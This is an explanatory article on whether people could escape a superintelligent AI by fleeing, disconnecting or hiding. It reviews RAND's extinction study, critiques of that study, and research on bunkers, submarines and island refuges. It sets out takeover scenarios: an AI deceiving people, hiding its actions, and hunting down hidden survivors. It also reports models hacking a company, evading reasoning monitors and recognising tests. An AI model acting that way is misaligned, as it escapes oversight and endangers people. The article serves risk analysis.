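# Can people escape or withdraw from a superintelligent AI?

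## What running from a superintelligent AI would mean

Withdrawing from a superintelligent AI, a machine far cleverer than any human, means trying to stay safe from it by separating from it. People might move out of its reach, cut the connections it works through, or confine it before it can act on anything outside. The idea comes up in discussions of the risk that advanced AI could one day kill people or take power from them, usually as the practical question of whether people could go somewhere else, or switch things off, and carry on. Proposals include bunkers, remote islands, settlements on Mars, a worldwide shutdown of the internet and communities that live without AI. No superintelligent AI is known to exist, so nobody has tried any of these against one. The evidence on whether they would work comes from argument, experience with other disasters and the behaviour of weaker AI systems.

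### Superintelligence, rogue AI and AI takeover

Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has petitioned for a halt to its development, defines it in almost the same words, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about such systems, includes economic, scientific and military abilities in its definition. Those abilities are the ones that matter to anyone thinking of running. An AI that could only write proofs would pose little danger to a person hiding on an island, but a superintelligent one could use logistics, engineering and weapons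 against him.

Definitions of superintelligence differ on how capable an AI must be. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a survey of expert opinion, record one definition that requires an AI to surpass the brightest individual minds and another that requires it to surpass all of humanity combined. The gap could be large, since a system somewhat better than any single person might still lose to a state that organises millions of people against it.

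Present systems fall short of either version, though in some areas they have come close or gone further. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

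Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, took the episode as a sign that superintelligence is arriving. In a post reported by Raj (2026) in *Superintelligence is arriving*, he wrote that the remaining gaps "are no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Wang runs an AI laboratory and has an interest in the claim. The abilities he treats as minor gaps are also roughly those a machine would need to find and reach people in the physical world. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, calls current abilities "spiky", meaning superhuman in parts of mathematics but still weak in aspects of common sense. He nevertheless thinks superintelligence could be a year to 18 months off, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. CBS News reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it at one to ten years.

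There is no agreed test for when an AI has become superintelligent, as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes. It also cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the findings that current systems still make basic errors in long projects and cannot evade monitoring and resist shutdown well enough to cause a real loss of control. AI systems help build their successors, but none has yet built one alone.

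A rogue AI is one that acts outside human control and against what its developers and users intended. It need not be superintelligent, and the OpenAI test model that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 fits the term well enough. Most of the technical literature instead uses the phrase "loss of control", but writers mean very different things by it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study written for policymakers, reviewed the existing definitions and found no consensus. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any case in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in the same paper, uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is "no clear path to regaining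 control".

Whether withdrawal is relevant depends on how loss of control is defined. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that by the loosest standard, a chatbot that gets around one of its restrictions is already out of control, but people would have no reason to flee from that. The same paper describes a scale from the research organisation Apollo Research with three bands: deviations, which do harm below the level of national consequences; bounded loss of control, which is severe and hard to contain but still containable; and strict loss of control, which is permanent. Cutting connections makes most sense during bounded loss of control, when containment is still possible, while flight is mainly a plan for strict loss of control.

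AI takeover means that AI systems, not people, hold decisive power over the world. A rogue AI might attempt this and fail. Takeover might also happen without any single rogue act. The scenarios that Amadori and colleagues collect range from one system that cooperates until it can seize power to a long handover in which AI replaces people in one economic, political and social role after another.

Some experts expect the developers of a superintelligence to keep control of it and use it to dominate everyone else. Fleeing from them would not count as running from a superintelligent AI in the sense used here. The people fleeing might notice little difference, at least at first, but others could bargain with or overthrow the humans who controlled the AI.

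### Three ways to withdraw

The most familiar way to run from a superintelligent AI is to move away from it. A group might go into a stocked underground shelter, for example, and leave the AI with whatever it already controls. This appeals to people largely because they can do it without anyone's permission, but it protects only those who go.

People can also stay where they are and cut their network connections. If governments ordered every network operator to shut down the internet, an AI running in one data centre would have much more difficulty copying itself to another or sending instructions to machines elsewhere. A town that stops using AI is doing a milder version of this. A general shutdown would hurt everybody who depends on the networks, including people who never agreed that there was a threat.

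Developers can instead isolate the AI from the start, in a closed environment where it can act only through channels they permit. OpenAI took a step in this direction in the autumn of 2026. It had paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This is weaker than an air gap, which leaves a computer with no network connection to other systems. It also applies only during training, since a released model has to communicate with customers.

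These three forms differ in who must act and how early. Each developer must decide on containment before anyone knows whether it was necessary. Once something has gone wrong, many authorities must decide to disconnect the AI at about the same time. People can, in principle, wait longest to move away, but by then the AI may be at its strongest.

The kind of failure also matters. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as a swarm of AI agents competing for resources until they deplete a power grid or a financial market, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system tries to undermine human control. The paper recommends something like a circuit breaker for accidents and an escalating response to adversarial systems. An adversarial system might have anticipated a circuit breaker before people thought of using one.

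### Four kinds of threat

"An AI that wants people dead" is shorthand for a system whose goals, or whose plans for reaching them, include killing people. It need not hate them. It might kill people because only they could switch it off or build a rival. Such a system would still have reason to find and kill a hidden group of survivors, since a few thousand people could in time rebuild whatever made them dangerous.

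An AI could also kill people as a side effect. Most goals that a superintelligence might pursue would take large amounts of energy, materials and computing equipment. Amadori and colleagues give the example of a system that covers the surface of the Earth with data centres and energy infrastructure. People would die roughly as wildlife dies when a city spreads. Living far away would help, at least until the construction reached them.

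A third possibility is an AI that rules people and keeps them alive. Amadori and colleagues group permanent subjugation with extinction because they consider it about as irreversible. It is hard to guess how such an AI would treat people who tried to leave. If it needed human labour, it would have reason to stop them. If it only feared rebellion, it might let them go and watch them, or it might forbid any settlement it wasn't watching.

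Lastly, people might lose their influence slowly, without any attack. Firms and governments would hand decisions to AI because it decides better or faster, and those that held back would fall behind. The *Incident Management* paper says that people who depend too heavily on AI for a long time can lose survival skills, control over infrastructure, or the ability to agree to shut the systems off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control even if no AI gains it, and asks readers to pay more attention to the abilities humans have lost than to what AI systems can do.

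The word "escape" fits this last threat least well, because there is no pursuer and no particular day on which to leave. Withdrawal would mean refusing to use the systems while everyone else kept using them, and those who refused would still share a planet with institutions largely run by AI. One threat can also lead to another, because a population that has handed over its power grids and armies is easy to rule, as well as unable to stop others from building over its land.

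### Four questions that decide whether withdrawal works

When judging a proposed escape, it helps to ask whether the AI can follow, whether people can live without what they leave behind, whether they have enough warning time, and whether the AI would choose to pursue them. Warning time is the time between recognising a threat and the last moment when withdrawal could still work. The answers depend heavily on the threat, as three older dangers show.

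A river flood can destroy a town without reaching the hills above it, so a family that walks uphill is safe. Gauges upstream often give hours or days of notice, the family needs food and blankets only until the water drops, and nothing is searching for them. All four facts make escape easier, and much of people's instinct that they can run from danger probably comes from dangers like this.

A pandemic is harder to escape. The pathogen spreads through human travel, though it has no plans. An island may escape entirely if it closes its harbour before the first infected passenger lands, but may gain very little by closing it a day later. The right moment is hard to recognise because infected people can feel well for days. The harbour may then have to stay closed for months or years, and medicines and spare parts run out long before the danger passes.

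A hostile army can follow people over hills and across water. It hides its preparations to give them as little warning as possible, and it can starve out a refuge it doesn't want to storm. Yet refugees from armies do survive, for two reasons. Pursuit takes soldiers, fuel and time, and a few families in the mountains are seldom worth sending a battalion after. Most refugees also have a destination, usually a country that the army is unwilling or unable to invade.

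Fleeing an AI that wanted people dead would be like fleeing an army, except that hiding places and neutral countries might not offer safety. A system that commanded enough machines might search a mountain range easily, and there may be no neutral country unless some other power, human or artificial, could hold the AI off. An AI that harmed people through construction would be more like a flood that keeps rising for years. It would not hunt anyone, but people would need a refuge that the construction never reached. An AI that ruled would be like an occupying army, with its own reasons to let people leave or to hold them. The slow loss of human influence would be most like a pandemic, because exposure comes through ordinary, useful contact, but there would be no first case to prompt people to isolate themselves.

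People fleeing a superintelligent AI would have to be self-sufficient, meaning able to live and replace their equipment without outside supplies. Flood refugees do not need this ability because the rest of the country is intact and can send them supplies. If an AI held the factories, or if people had shut down the networks that run them, nobody would be able to send supplies.

Current AI gives its most direct evidence on the question of warning time, and that evidence points towards short notice. MIRI recalls that in the board game Go, AI went within about a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go is a closed game with a clear score, whereas power over the physical world requires fuel and factories, and people might notice the factories being built. Progress could still speed up if AI took over AI research. In November 2026 OpenAI released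 GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to meet the "High" threshold for self-improvement on the company's own risk scale. The company's safety documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also records that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Neither finding shows a hidden plan, but people who meant to leave at the first clear sign of trouble would be relying on tests of this kind to provide it.

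### The main positions

Some people think nowhere would be safe, because a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre any human effort to resist it. On this view, moving far away or into a bunker would only change the order in which people died. Others think separation would give people some chance of survival, because a refuge that failed against a determined superintelligence might still protect its occupants from one that was weaker or less interested in them. People new to the subject often say that disconnecting a superintelligence would be easy, because computers need electricity and cables, and people control both.

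The remaining position is that only prevention works. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, and it calls for an aggressive policy response before that happens. People who hold this position often also believe that nowhere is safe, though a person could hold either view without the other. Some experts see nothing to run from. Amadori and colleagues reproduce estimates of the chance of human extinction from uncontrolled superintelligence that range from 0%, from the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to above 95%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to study the risk systematically.

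## Whether an AI could reach everyone on Earth: RAND's extinction study

More than eight billion people live on Earth, in places as different as Tokyo and the villages of the high Arctic. Killing all of them would be difficult for anyone, which gives humanity some protection even if nobody plans to flee. In May 2025, three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines how far that protection goes. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people seemed too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for an AI to wipe them out with any tool it might have.

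The team then tried to prove itself wrong. It counted only the death of every human as extinction, so a collapse of civilisation that left survivors did not qualify. It also considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

This makes the study hard to compare with the probabilities that AI researchers give. Vermeer cites forecasts of a 0 to 10 percent chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100, and doubts that such figures help policymakers. Some researchers have since gone well above that range. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no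 regulation or coordinated slowdown. RAND examined only whether an AI could carry out its plans, while each of those numbers also depends on guesses about what people will build and what goals the AI will have.

### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The RAND team thought some people would most likely survive even if an AI could launch them all. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. A nuclear winter, in which smoke and ash block sunlight and ruin harvests, would reach people far from any target. But the team calculated that even strikes on the areas with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

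A disaster smaller than the meteor might still kill every human, so the comparison is less comforting than it sounds. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 academic review, notes that past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened now. The number and spread of people are a stronger reason to expect survivors. The RAND authors found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study.

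That finding holds for today's arsenals. In the forum discussion *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, the original poster accepted that larger arsenals, or nuclear weapons used together with other weapons of mass destruction, could make extinction significantly more likely. The world had more than 70,000 warheads during the Cold War. A government, or an AI that controlled its arms industry, could build that many again.

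### Pathogens

Being spread out helps less against disease, because infected people carry it from place to place. The size of the human population still helps a great deal. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.9999 percent of eight billion people to leave only 8,000.

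But the survivors would be scattered. If one person in 10,000 lived, a city of a million would have about a hundred survivors and a village of 500 would probably have none. Many would be alone and would have to find one another before they could rebuild anything. A community that the disease never reached would be much better off, because it would still have its families, tools and skilled workers.

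Those untouched communities were central to the RAND analysis. The team judged that someone could probably design pathogens that killed nearly everyone they infected, so humanity could not count on some people being naturally resistant. But it expected some communities to isolate themselves once they saw a species-ending pandemic coming. The AI would then have to reach each of them, by infection or otherwise. Vermeer calls their isolation inevitable, which seems too strong, since some would close their harbours too late.

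The AI would also endanger itself, because as people died, nobody would be left to run power stations and data centres. The RAND authors thought the infrastructure that AI depends on today would almost certainly shut down. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, describes a sceptic whose case rests on this dependence. The sceptic expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can sustain itself without people, so that if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out but some humans would survive. This argument assumes that the AI would attack before it could do without people. A superintelligence would presumably know that it needed human maintainers, and could wait until machines could replace them.

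RAND's finding on pathogens was the least certain of the three. RAND could not determine whether the scenario presented a likely extinction risk, and wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately changing the whole planet's climate. The team concluded that an AI could not cause extinction by speeding up ordinary global warming, because people would move to places that were still habitable, at the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that enough of these gases would make all of Earth uninhabitable.

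Dispersion gives no protection in this case, because an attacker would not need to find anyone. Every hiding place would heat up along with the rest of the planet. The RAND researchers called this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

The RAND researchers were much less sure how an AI would be instrumental in causing the effect. The AI would have to organise chemical production on a very large scale while hiding its purpose, its activities and their results. People would have a chance to notice and stop it, but only if they were still watching. A group that had withdrawn to a remote island would struggle to discover the factories and be unable to close them, so its safety would depend on the people it had left behind.

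### What the AI would need

From the three scenarios the authors drew four capabilities that an AI would need before it could wipe out humanity:

- an objective to cause human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide its actions for long enough to succeed;
- the ability to survive and keep operating without human maintainers.

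The team judged that an AI lacking any one of them would fail. But Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The study concludes that extinction by any of the three routes can't be ruled out, but is implausible unless someone or something sets out to cause it. Even then, it would be immensely hard to bring about. Vermeer adds that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

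The intent to kill everyone could also come from a person who wanted humanity dead and gave an AI that goal. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts worry both about people losing control of AI and about people using extremely powerful AI as a weapon.

RAND's finding about intent is also limited to three methods, all of which resemble weapons. An AI that covered the planet with data centres and power plants would not fit any of them, and could kill people without aiming to. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophic risk from AI does not require an explicit intention to harm humanity. Another sceptic in *Why They Disagree* answers that Earth lacks the energy and materials for runaway growth of this kind, and that a system which destroyed its surroundings would destroy itself. That may be right, but people need farmland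 and fresh water, and could run out of both well before a machine ran out of metal and sunlight.

### One blow or a long campaign

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to human survival, argued in a reply the following month that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone in the territory they want. It gave the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million and was enough to make the Netherlands surrender.

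The Observatory argued that an AI could follow the same order. It would show enough force to make resistance look pointless, and might also use the media to weaken people's will to resist or pay them to do what it needed. Once in control, if it wanted to, it could cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory also objected that RAND had no reason to assume a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods people already knew about.

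Most of RAND's reassuring numbers are estimates of how many people would survive a single attack, either the explosion of every nuclear warhead or one pandemic. In places, though, the researchers also considered what could happen after the first attack. They required the AI to pursue isolated communities afterwards, and they noted that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so that each could be less deadly on its own. They also warned that even a viable surviving population could face a high risk of extinction, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

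But RAND mostly treated the follow-up as an obstacle for the AI. It pictured an attacker trying to kill the remaining survivors while its own power supply was failing. The Observatory pictured an AI that had taken over a working society and could use its factories, records and police to look for anyone who had escaped. Much of the disagreement is about which situation is more likely, and the study did not set out to compare them.

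A scattered population can survive a single blow if the attacker misses some of it, but in a campaign each group has to stay hidden year after year. If a thousand groups were hiding and an AI had a 1 percent chance of finding each group in any given year, about 366 groups would remain after a century. After a thousand years, the chance that even one remained would be about 4 percent.

The numbers are only an illustration, and the true rate could rise or fall. An AI might search faster as it built more machines, or more slowly once it had found everybody who was easy to find. The survivors could also have children and start new settlements faster than the AI discovered the old ones, although a growing population is harder to hide.

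The Observatory's argument has its own weakness, because it assumes an AI that is already in control. To take over, the AI would still need two of RAND's four capabilities: control of physical systems and the ability to persuade or deceive people. It could do without the other two for a long time, since people living under its rule could maintain its machines and it need not have decided to kill anyone. Taking control first therefore looks easier than the route RAND studied, though still difficult.

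Rotterdam is also an imperfect precedent. The German occupation of the Netherlands ended in 1945 because armies from outside defeated Germany, whereas an AI that controlled the whole world would have no outside enemy. That difference favours the Observatory. But an AI that no longer feared people would have lost one of its main reasons to kill them, and might have reasons to leave some alone, so unlimited time makes extinction possible but not necessarily likely.

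### Surviving without escaping

RAND would not count it as extinction if a few thousand people survived in remote valleys, though they might have lost nearly everything that makes survival worth planning for. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three outcomes that people discussing AI risk often conflate. Human extinction means that no humans are left alive. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may still be alive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable future for civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way of regaining it.

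The same authors agree with RAND that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live far apart in different circumstances and some could adapt even after severe disruption. Their other two outcomes could happen without an AI reaching everyone on Earth. Disempowerment need not involve a disaster, and they allow that it could coincide with material prosperity. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, who also worked on an earlier study of gradual disempowerment, thinks disempowerment could happen either quickly, through a rogue AI, or slowly. Living far from other people does little to prevent the slow version.

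To escape, people would therefore have to be able to increase in number and rebuild without the AI's permission, not just stay alive. Survivors of a nuclear war might manage this if no AI were still running, and Vermeer says they would have the potential to reconstitute the species. If a hostile AI were still running, rebuilding would put them in danger, because roads, radio transmitters and lit towns would make them easier to find and make them seem more of a future threat.

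A hidden group might respond by deliberately staying small and poor, perhaps for centuries. Its members would be alive because an AI had not noticed them or had not bothered with them, and they could not change its mind. A shelter built in advance could at least keep several thousand people together, with skills and supplies scattered survivors would lack, but they too would eventually have to come out.

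## Bunkers, islands and other shelters

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Sutskever said that entering the bunker would be optional. The journalist Karen Hao reported the quote in her book *Empire of AI*, and Fortune (2025) repeated it from an extract in The Atlantic.

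News outlets differ on what the bunker was for. NDTV described it as protection from an end-of-the-world "rapture" set off by the release of AGI. Fortune reported that Sutskever thought the scientists would need protection because governments would want the technology so badly, and the longer extract on Slashdot supports this reading. The extract's account of the exchange comes from one researcher who was in the room, though NDTV says Sutskever raised the idea more than once. Nobody has publicly identified such a bunker.

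Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli army gas masks and a piece of land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to (quoted in SFist, 2016). He had three dangers in mind: a lethal synthetic virus, an AI that attacks people, and nations fighting over scarce resources with nuclear weapons. His backup plan for a pandemic was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand. Fortune (2023) later combined two of the dangers into an AI uprising that sets nations fighting over resources. Most of what Altman listed would help in a nuclear war or a breakdown of public order, but none of it would do much against a capable AI.

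Stories about other billionaires' shelters are harder to check. Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* repeats a report that wealthy people are building some on New Zealand's South Island. It adds that the value of these "bolt-holes" is debatable and that New Zealanders have grown resentful of the idea. Companies that sell shelters publish figures, but they have an interest in overstating their business. Beckstead's *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015) records that Radius Engineering had built 1,100 shelters by 2010, about a third of them around Washington, DC. Another company, Vivos, had received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places by late 2012.

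A private shelter can also fail if its owners arrive late. Turchin and Green point out that a family who fly in after a pandemic has started may bring the disease with them. They think the safest place would be one where a prepared crew already lives.

### Refuges in the research literature

Unlike people who buy bunkers, researchers who write about refuges mostly want to keep alive a group that could rebuild civilisation if everyone else died. They care little about who is in it.

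In *Existential Risks*, Jebari (2014) proposes refuges as protection against unforeseen extinction events. He borrows the idea from engineers, who add independent safety barriers to a system because they expect it to fail in ways they cannot predict. His refuge would be underground and far from cities, with a small nuclear reactor, indoor farms and provisions for at least a few decades. It would house about 150 people, most of them aged 18 to 40. That number is meant to limit conflict as well as preserve the species, and it comes from an estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain.

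People would live in Jebari's refuge all the time, because if they entered only in an emergency, they could bring in a pathogen with a long incubation period. The state would draft residents by lot, as it does jurors, quarantine them for a few weeks and replace them every year or so. Jebari compares the cost of the refuge to that of a US Navy Ohio-class submarine, which carries a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, he argues, the refuge would be far cheaper than a colony on the Moon.

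Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, call "surface independence" the gold standard. It means complete isolation from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. People and machines give off heat, so a sealed underground refuge would slowly overheat unless its builders sent the heat into rock, groundwater or a glacier, or up to the surface.

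The sea solves the heat problem, which is one reason Turchin and Green prefer submarines in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*. They calculate that an Ohio-class submarine could carry 1,416 tons of supplies in place of its 24 missiles, enough to last its crew five years at 5 kilograms per person per day. A submarine can also go only about five years without an overhaul in port, and the longest known stay underwater is about three months. A table in the paper gives a more cautious estimate of six months of independence for a converted submarine.

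On islands, people could grow food instead of relying on stored supplies. Turchin and Green look for islands thousands of kilometres from any large settlement, with fertile land, fresh water, a harbour and high ground, and preferably no airport. They think a population of 100 to 1,000 would be best. One of their favourites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with about 45 people at a scientific station and 3,000 sheep. Kerguelen has no large trees, so survivors might never be able to build a ship and leave.

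Turchin and Green think that New Zealand could maintain at least mid-20th-century technology by itself, and that its people might resettle the Earth within several centuries. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson also studied whole island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics in a 2020 paper, and later as refuges from nuclear winter.

| Refuge | People | How long it could last | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
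| Swiss communal bunkers | about 8.6 million places | 4.5 months of food | not given | Beckstead |
| Vivos private shelters (planned) | 6,000 | 1 year of food | not given | Beckstead |
| Permanently staffed underground refuge | about 150 | a few decades | $2 billion, possibly ten times more | Jebari |
| Old submarine, converted | 100–300 | 6 months | up to about $1 billion | Turchin and Green |
| New refuge submarine | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion | Turchin and Green |
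| Giant "Ark" submarine | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | $20–100 billion | Turchin and Green |
| Remote island | 100–1,000 | possibly thousands of years | not given | Turchin and Green |

### Which catastrophes a refuge suits

Beckstead is the main sceptic in this literature. In his account, a refuge helps only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. He argues that a refuge would not help in most catastrophes, either because enough people and skills would survive without it ("underkill") or because the refuge would be destroyed too ("overkill"). He classes runaway AI as overkill, along with alien invasion, because such powerful hostile forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors".

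An engineered pandemic comes closest to being a disaster that only people in a refuge would survive, but Beckstead doubts that even this would kill everyone else. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already live in isolation, and an attacker would have to make a special effort to infect them all. He sees more promise in refuges after a social collapse. Scattered survivors might have the food and skills they needed but be unable to organise themselves, while a refuge would hold a group already working together.

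Turchin and Green reply that Beckstead underestimates the dangers of new technology, especially the possibility that someone will release several engineered diseases at once. They also argue that large catastrophes are much rarer than medium ones, so a disaster bad enough to require a refuge will seldom be bad enough to destroy it. For example, an impact by an asteroid 10 kilometres across, which a submarine might survive, is about 30 times as likely as an impact by one 100 kilometres across, which would kill everyone.

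That argument doesn't apply well to AI. An AI that began as a medium-sized disaster could build more machines and become a large one, unlike an asteroid, whose size is fixed. Turchin and Green class a malicious superintelligence as "always overkill", so they agree with Beckstead here. Jebari could still answer that refuges are meant for unforeseen dangers. Beckstead responds that unforeseen disasters will probably fail his test for the same reasons as the known ones.

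### What a refuge is worth

Based on Beckstead's conditions, a refuge's value is roughly the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone outside but not inside, times the chance that the refuge works, times the chance that its people recover. The numbers that follow are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance this century of a pandemic that kills everyone outside a sealed refuge. The refuge has a 50 percent chance of working, and the people in it have a 40 percent chance of rebuilding:

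0.001 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0002

The refuge would lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 5,000, but it would be a very expensive way to save the people inside. A $2 billion refuge with 150 residents would save 0.075 lives on average, or about one life for every $27 billion, before running costs. Beckstead similarly argues, without giving numbers, that refuges look attractive only to people who give great weight to future generations.

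Suppose instead that the threat is an AI that is ten times as likely as the pandemic to kill everyone outside, but overlooks the refuge one time in ten. The first factor is then 0.001 again and the second can stay at 0.5, but the chance of recovery falls sharply. A pathogen that spreads only between people dies out when it has nobody left to infect, whereas the AI may still be there when the survivors come out. They have a 40 percent chance of recovery only if it has broken down or stopped targeting them by then.

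If there is a 10 percent chance of that, the refuge is worth 1 in 50,000, and at a 1 percent chance it is worth 1 in 500,000. If the AI is certain to stay in power and to kill anyone who comes out, the refuge can delay extinction but not prevent it.

The survivors could stay inside longer and hope the AI eventually fails, but their equipment would be failing too. A refuge with a 50 percent chance of lasting 20 years has about a 3 percent chance of lasting a century, if the risk of failure is the same every year.

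Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone might object that these numbers start too low. If the chance of an AI killing everyone outside were 50 percent, the refuge would be worth 1 in 10,000 even with a 1 percent chance of the AI going away. That is half as good as the pandemic refuge and arguably worth $2 billion. But people who give such high odds usually imagine an AI that overlooks almost nothing and never goes away, so they would have to lower the other numbers.

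### Reasons to prepare anyway

A refuge makes most sense against an AI attack that would end on its own. Turchin and Green describe a computer virus, perhaps developed by a military, that makes drones, self-driving cars and household robots attack people. The attack would end when the machines ran out of energy and nobody was making more. Until then, people might survive in a submarine in a remote part of the ocean, or on an island without robots. RAND's point about maintenance also applies here, since an AI that attacked before it could run its own power stations would not last long. Turchin and Green concede that most people in AI safety think superintelligence is both more likely and more dangerous than such a virus.

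AI could also help a person design a pathogen. Survivors would then have to avoid a terrible pandemic, but not a hostile AI. Islands have a good record against disease. According to Turchin and Green, New Caledonia and American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 influenza because they enforced strict quarantines. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) reports that Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams found that China and Western Australia were successful refuges in the first two years of COVID-19. China has long land borders and more than a billion people, so a refuge from a pandemic may not have to be small or remote.

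Neither China nor Western Australia kept COVID-19 out for good. China struggled with the Omicron variant, and Western Australia decided to open its borders, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges*. The delay was still useful because people elsewhere were developing vaccines. If a pathogen killed everyone elsewhere, a refuge would have to last until the pathogen was gone or develop a vaccine itself.

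Countries might also go to war over AI, which is close to what Sutskever reportedly feared. Shelters are well suited to war. Beckstead cites a 1979 US government estimate that an all-out nuclear war with Russia would kill 35 to 77 percent of Americans within 30 days. Many people would survive without a shelter, so humanity's survival would not depend on one, but a good shelter could easily save a particular family. A bunker full of leading AI scientists would be a special case because it would contain the people whom rival governments most wanted to capture or kill, and Turchin and Green warn that bunkers in known locations become targets in wartime.

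These are decent reasons for a government to pay for refuges and for a worried person to keep some water and batteries, but they have little to do with outlasting a superintelligence.

### Hiding from an AI that stays

If the AI remained in power, people in a refuge would depend on never being noticed. People have a mixed record of keeping secrets. During the Cold War, the US government built a secret bunker for Congress beneath the Greenbrier, a resort hotel in the eastern United States, and a journalist exposed it in 1992.

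Jebari wants the location of his refuge to be a state secret, but he also wants to replace its residents every year. After 20 years, about 3,000 people would have lived there. Builders, suppliers and the officials who ran the lottery would also know about it. An AI might be able to find the refuge without searching the landscape, by looking through reactor orders, excavation contracts and former residents' old messages. If it did search the landscape, the waste heat that Baum and his co-authors worry about might reveal the location.

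Remote islands are mapped, and their remoteness can attract attention. German forces used remote islands as secret bases during the Second World War, and the Allies later sent cruisers to Kerguelen to check whether Germans were hiding there. An AI searching for people could list good hiding places as easily as Turchin and Green did.

Submarines are the hardest of the three to find, because they can move and navies design them to avoid detection. They still have to come into port eventually, and an AI that couldn't find them at sea could watch the harbours.

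The remaining hope for people in hiding is that a hostile AI wouldn't bother to look for them. Turchin and Green suggest that hunting down small groups in remote places might take more resources than it was worth if they posed no immediate threat to the AI's interests, although they add that "over time the AI's risk calculation might change". This is plausible for an AI that has enemies elsewhere and few machines to spare. An AI that had already won would have more machines and no more urgent use for them. The AI's indifference would be a hidden group's best protection, but the group could do very little to secure it beyond staying small and harmless.

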